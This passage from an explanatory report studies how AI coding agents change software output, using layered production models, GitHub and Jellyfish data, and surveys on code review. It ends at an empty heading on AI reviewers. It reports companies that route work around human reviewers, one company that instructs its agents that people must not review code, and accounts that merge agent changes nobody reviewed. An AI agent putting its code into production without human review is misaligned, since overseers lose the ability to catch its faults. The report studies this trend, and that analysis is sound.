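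Demirer and colleagues use this idea to model software production. Their model has six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer after the first combines the output of the layer below with effort at its own level, such as checking and coordination. The two ways a tool can help, augmenting a person and partly automating the work, become the two terms in the equation for effective effort at a layer:

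effort = B × h + min(a, φ × r)

B is how much AI multiplies the work of a person who spends h hours doing the task directly. a is the quantity of AI output, r is the hours people spend checking it, and φ is how much they can check in an hour. If an agent writes 1,000 lines and a person spends two hours checking them at 200 lines an hour, 400 lines count and the other 600 don't count until someone checks them. If φ is infinite, nobody needs to check anything and all 1,000 lines count, which Demirer and colleagues call full automation.

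Suppose the output of one layer grows by a factor A, and people put in the same effort as before at the layer above. Output there grows by:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ says how strongly a layer depends on what comes from below. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in code raises the output of the next layer by about 0.5%. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Taking θ as 0.5 purely for illustration, an eightfold increase in code gives:

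[0.5 × 8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.26

Eight to the power of −3 is 1/512, so the first term is close to zero and nearly all of the sum comes from the second term, the effort that hasn't changed. A hundredfold or millionfold increase in code would shrink the first term further but still give a gain of 1.26. Passing that gain through a second layer reduces it to 1.10.

| Gain from eight times as much code, with θ = 0.5 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1 |
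|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 1.26 | 2.83 |
| After two layers | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Largest possible gain after one layer | 1.26 | no limit |

At σ = 1 the formula reduces to A^θ, here the square root of eight, and each layer keeps the same fraction of the gain, measured in logarithms. With complements, the first layer removes most of the gain. In the left-hand column, the first layer cuts a 700% increase to 26%, and the next cuts that to 10%.

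The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumed θ. Demirer and colleagues expect θ to be close to 1 where one layer consists almost entirely of the layer below, as when a developer groups lines of code into a commit. With θ at 0.9, the eightfold gain becomes a 2.14-fold gain, and the ceiling is 2.15-fold. In the model, whenever σ is below 1, the gain has a ceiling and shrinks as it moves up the layers.

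A tool increases releases more when it acts nearer the release. With σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, an agent that multiplies code output by eight two layers before the release raises releases by 10%, while a tool that raises output by only 50% one layer before the release raises them by 16%. Of the six layers, autocomplete's output still has five to pass through before a release, and an autonomous agent's has two.

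The idea behind the model is older than AI coding tools. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) studies production in which a mistake in any one task can spoil the result. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the qualities of the tasks multiply. Five tasks that each go right 99% of the time give a good product 95% of the time. If one of them slips to 80%, the figure falls to 77%, and doing the other four perfectly would raise it only to 80%. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (Jones, 2008) uses the related idea of weak links to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a company has an infinite amount of every task but one. If σ is below 1, total output then equals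 the output of that one task.

### If people move to the slow step

The calculation above holds everyone's effort fixed, which is unrealistic because a developer who saves 24 hours of writing can spend them reviewing. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they kept effort fixed because the full problem has no neat solution.

For a single layer, suppose a developer used to split the week evenly between writing and everything after it, and that this was the best split available. If writing becomes eight times as productive and the split stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1.26. If the developer can change the split, the best choice is to spend about 17% of the week writing, which raises output by a factor of 1.95. The ceiling on the gain also rises, from 1.26 to 2.52. Shifting time to the later work therefore recovers much of the lost gain, but a ceiling remains.

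Moving freed developers to review affects the queue most. If they raise the team's review capacity from 10 changes a day to 12, the 9.5 changes that arrive each day spend 0.4 days in review instead of 2, almost as little as before the team used agents. A long review queue is therefore a sign that a company hasn't moved developers to review, or can't, perhaps because only two of them know the payment code well enough to approve a change.

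Amdahl's law still largely holds, because it already counts the hours saved on writing as available for other work. Extra reviewers might shorten the refund change's 20 hours of review, but not its 25 hours of rollout, because adding developers doesn't give the canary more refunds to process.

Developers seem to be shifting from writing code to reviewing it, though slowly. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same people twice about the time they spent on six activities. By the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code than they would without AI, and reviewing was the only activity that took more time on average. Only 8% reported both a further fall in writing time and a rise in reviewing time between the two rounds, but 81% had already cut their writing time by the first round, which left little room for a further fall.

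The time saved can also go into doing the remaining work better. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker with a fixed amount of time, whose output is the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, as in Kremer's theory. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for each of the others and does them better. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reads through documents and takes more care over strategy. The refund developer could likewise write a more careful specification, which might prevent a fault that a count of pull requests would not show.

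### If the work changes shape

All three formulas assume a fixed list of steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that the larger gains come from changing the list. In their model, a person has to check AI output, but when an AI system does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person only needs to check the output of the last step.

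Suppose an agent can write the refund code, write its tests and update the documentation, and that checking takes two hours whether the result covers one step or all three. (The numbers are invented and exclude the agent's own time.) If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, checking the steps separately takes 6.7 hours on average, including repeats. Letting the agent do all three before checking takes 2.7 hours on average, even though all three are right only 73% of the time and the agent has to start again when any of them is wrong. At 50% reliability per step, checking only at the end of each attempt takes 16 hours on average, and checking each step takes 12. The two approaches take equal time at about 58%.

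So an agent can improve for a long time with only small benefits, until one more improvement makes it worth reorganising the work and the gain jumps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found some support for this in data on what people use AI for across many occupations. The steps done by AI tended to be next to each other, and people in jobs where the steps suited to AI were scattered used it for fewer of them. The evidence is indirect, partly because the order of the steps in each occupation came from a language model.

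Forecasts made with Amdahl's law are least reliable when the workflow is reorganised. The formula still holds, but p, the share of the time that gets sped up, describes the old workflow. If a chain covers the tests as well as the writing, p in the refund example rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the maximum speedup rises from 1.43 to 1.67. In the layered model, removing one of two layers raises the speedup from 1.10 to 1.26. The review queue may get shorter if reviewers receive one large change in place of three small ones, or longer if they receive three times as many large ones.

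### If agents take over the slow step

The most radical objection is that agents will take over the slow steps that people do now. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that the time for this has already come in code review. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code. The cost of that time stays constant, while agents catch a growing share of the faults that used to justify it. Agents also review code immediately, which removes the delay.

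If that is correct, the queue explanation does not apply to review at all, because a company can rent as much machine capacity as it needs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes something similar at a company with a mandate to double its output, which kept up by sending work around its human reviewers, not by getting them to review faster. Whether automated review catches enough is a separate question. Pavlenko and colleagues, who are trying to automate every stage at Microsoft, call review a mostly open problem. They have built agents that imitate expert reviewers and say these shorten the cycle, based on experience but so far no systematic data.

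Their results do suggest how much automating several stages can add. Their system chooses what to optimise, writes and tests the code, and runs an automated critic over it before people review it. One team using it produced 0.35 pull requests per engineer-hour, which Pavlenko and colleagues estimate at 4.7 times the rate of manual work and three times that of the best coding agents. These estimates imply that coding agents alone were about 1.6 times as productive as manual work. However, the 0.35 leaves out the 57% of the team's time that went into building the system and connecting projects to it. With those hours included, the rate is about twice that of manual work and 1.3 times that of coding agents, though the set-up time per change should fall as the team makes more changes. The system also handles only work with a measurable goal, such as making a query faster. Microsoft has a commercial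 interest in the results because it sells coding agents.

When steps are complements, automating more of them raises the limit on the overall speedup, but the limit remains until no human step is left. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of U.S. productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks and had only improved the machines they already used. Growth came mainly from automating one weak link after another. The exact figure should be treated with caution because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth won't accelerate greatly until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

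If agents did the writing, tests and review for the refund in no time, the change would still take 40 hours, a speedup of 2.5. Fifteen of those hours go to agreeing what the feature should do. According to iStart's *AI coding runs into real-world limits*, Bain has since made much the same point about whole companies, saying that engineers who deliver five times faster need business teams that come up with things to build at the same pace. An agent could propose who should bear the card fee, but somebody at the company still has to accept the cost. The company can shorten the other 25 hours only by widening the rollout on less evidence.

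## How much of the gain reaches finished releases

The layered model predicts that the number of releases rises much less than the amount of code. Demirer and colleagues, who built the model, also measured the increase at each layer by tracking the public GitHub work of more than 100,000 developers up to early 2026.

### Finding a fair comparison

The researchers first had to work out when each developer started using a tool. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave them confidential records of Copilot subscriptions and use. Other tools leave public traces. For Claude Code, as in the Cursor study, the first commit to a configuration file gives a rough starting date. Codex marks the branches it creates with its own prefix, and Copilot's autonomous agent opens pull requests from its own account.

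Developers often take up a new tool just as a busy period begins, when they would have written more code anyway. So the study paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier (or in the same week, for some tools). The partner had never visibly adopted any of the tools and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. Partners from the same year would have been a poor comparison, because by 2025 many people who seemed not to use AI were using it privately, and those who really didn't may have been less active. However, this method would count any general surge of activity in 2025 that was unrelated to the tool as part of its effect.

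The estimates below cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting is over. They show each developer's average percentage change compared with their partner.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
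| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

The paper rounds the last column to its headline figures of 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. No actual developer went through all of these changes, because the autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

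### Whether the 30% includes autonomous agents

The release figure is the sum of 10% for autocomplete and 20% for interactive agents, and includes no estimate for autonomous agents. Demirer and colleagues say the table has this gap because autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, and because a release covers a whole project, so nobody can divide it between the agent's work and the developer's.

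But an agent that can't publish a release can still write the code that lets a person publish one sooner. The 20% estimate for interactive agents probably includes some of that effect. It pools everyone who adopted either kind of agent, because people who adopt autonomous agents also use interactive ones much more. Of the roughly 14,100 adoptions it covers, about 10,400 were of Codex or Copilot's autonomous agent. The researchers could separate out the agent's own work for commits, but not for releases.

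The 30% is therefore an estimate for autocomplete plus an unknown mixture of the two kinds of agent. It should be compared with the 180% rise in commits if that mixture includes the full effect of autonomous agents, and with 145%, the sum without the agents' own commits, if it includes none of it. In either case, most of the gain in commits does not reach releases.

The 20% is also an average across groups with very different results. Releases rose by 38% among people who adopted Copilot's autonomous agent and 29% among those who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among adopters of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. The data can't show whether the tools differ that much or attract different people.

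### What the release count misses

For each week, the researchers took the projects a developer had worked on in the previous 12 weeks and counted how many published at least one release that week. A project that goes from one release a week to five still counts once, so the measure misses that gain. The estimate also excludes developers whose projects published no releases in the weeks before adoption, so it would miss someone who finished a first product with an agent's help. This exclusion removes almost nine in ten of the adoptions used in the commit estimate.

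Other features of the count may exaggerate the gain. Developers get credit for more releases when they work on more projects, even if each project publishes no faster, and adopters did work on more projects. The average also gives a hobbyist as much weight as a prolific professional. If one developer goes from one release to two and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. In the data, the tenth of developers whose projects had released most often before adoption showed no gain from agents (−0.7%, standard error 2.1), so total releases probably rose by less than 20%.

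Demirer and colleagues checked their method on tools without AI. Developers published 12% more releases after they started using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. That increase is larger than the one after adopting autocomplete and over half the one after adopting agents. Docker may have caused some of it, since packaging is part of releasing software. If all of it came from developers adopting tools when they were about to be busy, the gain from agents would be about 8%.

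These are all public projects. A company that handles card payments would keep its code private, as do most users of autonomous agents. In November 2025, only 24% of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent used it on any public project. A payment service may also never publish a GitHub release, since it deploys its changes instead. The last results date from the start of February 2026, so they miss newer models. That is probably a large omission, because the effect of Claude Code on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

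### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

In the layered model, gains have a ceiling only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from the autocomplete results alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain in the later layers must have passed through the earlier ones.

The calculation starts with the 228% rise in lines and applies the pass-through formula five times to predict the rise in files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. It assumes that σ and the weight θ are the same at every layer. The predictions came closest to the measurements with a σ of about 0.25 and a θ of about 0.75.

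| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Predicted from lines, σ = 0.25, θ = 0.75 | +54% | +30% | +19% | +13% | +9% |
| Predicted from files, σ = 1, θ = 0.65 | starting point | +31% | +19% | +12% | +8% |

The fit is good for a model with two unknowns, but the evidence that σ is below 1 comes almost entirely from one step, the drop from a 228% increase in lines to a 51% increase in files. The bottom row omits that step by starting from the measured increase in files. From there on, the predictions are about as accurate with σ at 1, which would mean no ceiling, as with σ at 0.25.

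The fall from lines to files also appears where no AI is involved. Docker adopters changed 183% more lines but only 68% more files. Line counts are erratic because one copied library or data file can add thousands of lines, which may explain part of the fall. The later layers show that gains shrink on the way to a release, but they give little evidence on whether there is a limit that faster coding can never pass. The researchers call the model highly stylised and the evidence suggestive.

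In the same model, a 741% rise in lines of code would lead to about 9% more releases if interactive agents affected only the number of lines. The measured rise in releases was 20%, which fits the model's assumption that agents also help at later layers.

### New apps that few people use

A release may go unused, so Demirer and colleagues collected records from four software marketplaces, covering January 2020 to May 2026.

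Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google's store for Android phones, the monthly number of new apps fell from more than 120,000 in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

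The researchers added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. They counted downloads for Android and Chrome, and ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. The totals for Apple and Android were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the total for Chrome kept falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

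The additional apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for new apps than before. The data can't separate these explanations. Three months is also a short time for an app to attract users, especially if its developer is still improving it.

Demirer and colleagues go further and argue that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit. They can fairly rule out a wave of new hits, since that would have raised total use. It is harder to rule out that people found apps that suited them better, because someone who swaps one budgeting app for another may be happier even though total use stays the same. And if the number of new apps doubles while the share rated by at least ten people falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that reach that threshold still rises by a third. An app built for a family or a small club would count as a failure by this measure, however useful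 it was.

None of this covers software that companies buy or write for themselves, and ratings and downloads are only indirect evidence of quality.

### What developers report to DORA

Surveys do reach people who work on private code. DORA's latest annual survey is from 2025. It ran none in 2026, though that May it published a report on the financial returns to AI, which DevOps Paradox discusses in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Nearly 5,000 people answered the 2025 survey (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) reports that 90% of them used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

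In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to the trade publication TechTarget. In DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, greater adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. The throughput result changed in the year when interactive agents spread, which fits the GitHub results. However, DORA measured things differently in the two years, so comparing them doesn't show how much the tools improved. RedMonk notes that in 2025 DORA also replaced its ranking of teams from low to elite with seven team types based on eight measures, including burnout and friction.

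Such an association means that people who reported using AI more also tended to report faster delivery, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference. If companies with good automatic tests adopt AI sooner, and also deploy more often because of those tests, a survey would find that AI users deploy more often even if AI had no effect on deployment. Statistical adjustment helps only with the differences the survey asked about. Answers can also influence each other, since someone who is enthusiastic about AI may remember the past few months as faster than they were. The developers in METR's first trial made that mistake right after finishing the work.

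Some of these objections apply less to the finding on instability. If AI users worked at better-run companies, or tended to see all of their work in a good light, they should have reported fewer failures too, but they reported more. Another hidden difference could still explain the finding, for example if companies in a hurry both adopt AI and skip checks.

The number of failed deployments is the number of deployments times the change failure rate. If a team deploys 10% more often and its change failure rate rises from 10% to 11%, it has 21% more failures to repair.

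Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved before instability fell, because teams always feel pressure to move faster.

### Companies that merge more pull requests

Records of developers' work don't rely on their memory. Jellyfish (2026), which sells software for measuring engineering teams, announced in March that companies in the top quarter for AI adoption merged twice as many pull requests per engineer as low adopters. The data covered more than 700 companies, 200,000 engineers and 20 million pull requests.

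The July edition of Jellyfish's benchmark covers more than 1,000 companies and 90 million pull requests. It groups companies by the share of their engineers who use AI coding tools at least three days a week, and the highest group merges 67% more pull requests per engineer than the lowest. The ratio may have fallen from 2 to 1.7 because the lowest group started using AI more, rather than because AI now helps less.

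Quality seems to have held up, at least by the one measure Jellyfish gives, which is the share of pull requests that companies revert (undo). Companies with heavier AI use reverted 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points more of their pull requests than companies with the lowest use, a relative increase of 4% to 8%. These figures imply that companies revert only about one pull request in 200, so the measure captures only a small part of what goes wrong.

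An earlier analysis by Jellyfish and OpenAI found that weekly pull requests per engineer rose from 1.36 at no AI adoption to 2.90 at full adoption. Neither company is neutral; OpenAI, for example, sells a coding agent. Each data point is one company in one week, according to a write-up from the AI Engineer conference, so the trend mixes differences between companies with changes within each company over time. Companies that pay for AI tools for everyone may also pay engineers more or have newer code.

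In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) deal with some of this by using the same company's data to compare firms before and after they adopted AI. Across 718 firms, they found that both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but that the gains only partly reached software output. Their paper thanks Jellyfish for the data and reports that the company checked it only for confidential information.

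### Whether a merged pull request is finished work

DORA's respondents report more instability, while the Jellyfish figures show hardly any more reverts. Both can be true because they count different things. Suppose an agent writes the partial refund without the unique number that prevents double payments. Some customers receive £40 instead of £20, and the next day a developer merges a fix. In the Jellyfish benchmark, this would count as two merged pull requests and no revert, so the mistake would make the team look faster. In DORA's survey, it would count as a failed deployment followed by an unplanned one.

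Teams could also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which followed 802 developers at the company that had to double its output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Merged pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with continued use. The additional pull requests were larger than before, and more of them were features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The developers therefore seem to have produced more, though the larger pull requests may partly reflect the longer code that agents write. The researchers describe the count as only a proxy for productivity.

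Epoch AI estimates how long each merged change would take to write by hand, which removes the incentive to split work up. But a feature nobody wanted counts as much as one customers had requested for years if both would have taken equally long to write.

Cycle time in the Jellyfish data also leaves out any delay between merging and deployment, because it runs from the first commit to the merge. According to Platform Engineering's *AI benchmarks* (2026), Nicholas Arcolano, who runs research at Jellyfish, stressed that none of the companies in the data let agents send code straight to production.

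Counts of deployments come closer to what users get, but they too can overstate it. In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), the blogger lethain describes meeting a personal goal of merging more than 100 pull requests in a week, with 115 in the calendar week and 170 in the best seven-day stretch. Agents running on the company's cloud system wrote 153 of the 170. Twenty of the 170 were internal tools and similar work. The other 150 or so went into production automatically, but they didn't necessarily reach customers, since a company can install new code on its machines and leave it switched off.

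## Code review

Review takes 20 of the 100 hours in the refund example. It is also the first stage where people have to deal with everything the agents have written, and at many companies it now takes longer than it used to.

### What a reviewer looks for

The colleague who reviews the partial refund first reads the description and the edited lines, then opens the surrounding code to see what else depends on the change. They check whether the service refuses a refund that would take the total above the original payment, and what happens if two people at the same shop press the button at once. They also check whether the tests cover those cases or only confirm that the code runs. Besides looking for faults, they consider whether the next developer will understand the code and whether shops needed the feature in this form.

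Code review also spreads knowledge of the code across a team, so more than one person can fix it. Reviews can be quick. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites a study at Google in which the median change was approved in under four hours and large changes in about five.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports how reviewers say agents have changed their work. It draws on interviews with 24 developers, most of them with very heavy review loads, and a survey of 2,590 others in July and August 2026. All worked at one large company, evidently Microsoft, which employs three of the four authors and sells coding agents. Only about 9% of those invited to take the survey responded, and people with complaints about reviewing may have been more likely to do so.

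Of the respondents who compared their code reviews with those they did before AI, 71% said their focus had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now catch many small mistakes first. Others had little choice, since more code was arriving than they could read line by line.

### Why agent-written changes are slow to read

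Agent-written changes tend to be longer. Jellyfish found in earlier research that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code on average, and pull requests also grew at the company with a mandate to double its output. Extra lines can create work for a reviewer beyond reading them. For example, if the payment service already has a function that adds up earlier refunds and the agent writes a second one, the reviewer has to find the first, compare the two and work out whether they ever return different results.

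The reasons behind the code are also harder to find out. A reviewer who finds something odd in hand-written code can ask the author, who will usually remember why it is there, but the person who submits an agent's code may never have known. Newman and colleagues' respondents complained of authors who don't take responsibility for what they submit. More of them agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less in advance, and 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% said they don't. Interviewees explained that trying out a design in code now takes so little effort that people skip the conversation. The debate about who pays the card fee may then happen during review, after somebody has implemented one of the answers.

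Agents write long explanations. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects started using agents, and found that the developers' pull request descriptions grew by 76.8%. Longer descriptions aren't necessarily better, because an agent can describe at length what the code does with no information about why the company wants it.

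AI-generated pull requests have 1.7 times the usual number of issues, and their bugs are harder to spot because the code looks so polished, according to *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026). LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, published the article about its own report on software releases. Length may account for part of the increase in issues, since a longer change has more places for something to go wrong.

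Suppose the agent remembers that each refund needs a unique number to prevent double payments. It names the number sensibly, adds a tidy comment and writes a test that passes. But it creates the number inside the loop that retries a failed request, so each attempt gets a new number and the refund could be paid twice. The mistake is a single line placed three lines too low. In hurried human code, a reviewer might have noticed careless names or a missing test and slowed down, but this code has no such signs.

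### What happened at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton's study shows how all this affects a company's output. They updated it in November 2026 with more recent data and larger estimates. The new figures below come secondhand from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* by the newsletter writer Chris Woodruff (2026).

The data, again from Jellyfish, cover 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. They include code changes, calendar entries and the tasks, or "issues", that teams track in Jira, and they show which AI tools each firm adopted and when. Chen and Stratton explain that a team resolves an issue once the code is running in production, so a resolved issue is closer to a finished feature than a merged pull request is.

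Like the Cursor study, this study uses difference-in-differences, but it compares firms that adopted agents with those that did so later or not at all. If one firm starts using agents in March 2025 and a similar one in January 2026, the second firm's record over those ten months shows roughly what the first would have done without agents.

Chen and Stratton justify the assumption of parallel trends by arguing that the adoption date depends largely on how long a firm takes over pilots, security checks and legal approval, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, but a firm that rushes an agent through legal approval may be reorganising its teams at the same time, and the estimated effect of the agent would then include the effect of the reorganisation.

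| After a firm adopts agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Time from pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

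(The total time to approval grew by less than either of its two parts, which is impossible for a single pull request. Presumably Chen and Stratton estimated each row separately.)

The gain in resolved issues is a little over a third of the gain in pull requests, so the firms now merge, or at least open, about 19% more pull requests for every issue they resolve. The older AI assistants had almost no effect on resolved issues.

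The 13.7% estimate needs some care because it has changed with each version of the paper. Jellyfish's summary of an early draft, which covered 500 companies, reported no significant rise in features shipped. The August 2026 version, with data up to March, found 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, and ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%. The newest estimate is above that limit. The five additional months of data may reflect better agents, or firms that had learned to use them. The sample also changed, from 718 firms to 655, so the three versions don't show a clean trend. But claims that the paper proves agents add nothing to finished work rely on an old draft.

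The firms also don't seem to have been finishing bigger issues, which a simple count would undervalue. In the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

In the refund example, a 56.1% rise would increase review time from 20 hours to about 31. If agents save 10 to 20 hours of writing, the extra 11 hours of review would make the whole change between one hour slower and nine hours faster than before. This is only a rough guide, because the firms' averages cover every kind of change, but it shows how longer reviews alone could offset most of a real gain in writing speed.

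There are 35.7% more pull requests and each takes 56.1% longer, so by Little's law about 2.1 times as many are in review at any moment. That is bad, but much milder than the sixfold wait that the simple queue formula gave for a similar rise in arrivals at a busy team. The firms seem to have avoided a longer wait by moving people into review. Review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so reviewers put about 6% more work into each one.

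If that is right, most of the extra delay comes from waiting for a reviewer, and probably also from waiting between rounds of comments, rather than from reading. Moving people has limits, too, because people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. For example, only people who know the payment ledger can quickly judge a change to it, and a firm can't add more of them by hiring.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years with their model of software production. If review stays as slow as it is now, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, because coding and review are complements and slow review limits the total. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Unlike Amdahl's law, the model accounts for AI's effect on the quality of the code that reaches reviewers, as well as the amount. Both projections depend on assumptions that nobody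 can check yet.

### Obstacle or filter

People disagree about how to respond to a longer review queue. *The End of Code Review* argues that companies can eliminate the queue because agents now catch enough faults to replace human reviewers. Some companies have already stopped using human reviewers. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code. By contrast, OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a free operating system project, require human review of every change.

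Woodruff, by contrast, sees the review bottleneck as "the control doing its job". The firms in the study produced 35.7% more pull requests but only 13.7% more finished work, and the number of reported bugs did not rise. Woodruff attributes the gap to reviewers catching poor code and sending it back. A few days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams under this pressure approve changes without careful review, but the study changed Woodruff's mind.

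Some of the evidence fits this reading. Reviewers at the 655 firms wrote more comments, and in the August version a larger share of changes needed revision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites earlier work in which project owners accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. But some of the numbers may have other explanations. Newman and colleagues' interviewees felt freer to nitpick now that the author is often a machine, and respondents tended to agree that authors take comments less personally, so reviewers may be writing more comments partly because they are blunter. Part of the gap between pull requests and finished issues may also come from work that nobody sent back, such as small tidying jobs that never belonged to an issue.

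The flat number of bug reports is the weakest part of the argument. It would also have stayed flat if the extra code had been fine before review and review had only added delay. Bug reports in Jira are also a poor measure of outages, on which the study has no data, as Woodruff admits. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned outages caused by AI-generated commits. That engineer's company now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

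A study could separate the two readings by letting randomly chosen changes skip human review and tracking what breaks, but none of these did. The closest evidence comes from the company with the mandate to double its output. As agents' share of its pull requests rose from almost none to about 90%, the load on each reviewer doubled, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments. Yet the company did not revert a larger share of its changes than before, and the rate of follow-up fixes stayed flat.

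This is limited evidence that much human review was unnecessary. Automated reviewers had taken over much of the checking by then, so the comparison is between human review and a mixture of human and machine review. Reverts, as in the Jellyfish benchmark, also capture only a small part of what goes wrong.

Reading a pull request catches some faults, though nobody can say how many. Waiting for a reviewer does not make the code any safer, and by Chen and Stratton's figures that wait has grown by about 60%.

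### Changes that nobody reviews

In many public projects, a developer can merge a change that nobody else has looked at. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) measures how often this happens with agents' work on GitHub. Projects review a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. But the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell steadily over the period studied, while the share for people's stayed about level. Agents' pull requests also merged faster than people's in every month.

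Those faster merges don't necessarily contradict the longer approval times at the 655 firms, because the two results come from different comparisons. Chen and Stratton compare all the pull requests at a firm before and after it adopts agents. The GitHub comparison is between agents' and people's pull requests in the same months, and it includes many projects where one person owns the code and has nobody to wait for.

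*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses code review in public AI research and development projects as a rough measure of how much attention people still give to the code. Reviewers looked at about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, before agents were common. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs.

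The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, however many changes they submit. In an invented example, 90 developers each open ten pull requests, and reviewers look at 80% of them. One person with a fleet of agents opens 300, and reviewers look at 25%. The review rate is 66% over all 1,200 pull requests, but 79% when averaged over the 91 people. In the real data, reviewers looked at fewer than 30% of the pull requests from "fleet operators", people who use automation to submit large numbers of changes.

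The typical developer who uses an agent seems to get as much review as anyone else, and unreviewed code comes largely from a few very productive accounts. If more developers come to work that way, the overall review rate will fall. However, AI use was detectable in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the study, and the rest surely include some that agents wrote without leaving a detectable sign. These hidden cases make developers who use agents and those who don't look more alike than they are.

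By mid-2026, reviewers in these projects also left about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, whether or not the code showed signs of AI. Over the same period, the amount of code a typical regular contributor produced rose by 183%. Reviewers therefore probably write more comments in total, but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

Awan found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived in a project, but they changed just as much in comparison projects where no agent had visibly opened a pull request. Agents may therefore not be the direct cause, and Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. However, developers in the comparison projects may still have been using AI in their own editors and sending their colleagues longer changes, which would make it hard to separate the effect of AI tools from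 the wider trends.

At the companies Jellyfish serves, comments per line seem to have risen, since comments per change grew much faster than the length of a change. Companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, as Woodruff concedes. Review there still filters code, but under strain. In open projects, and at a company chasing a numerical target, more code passes through review with less attention, and review filters it less well than it once did.

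### AI reviewers

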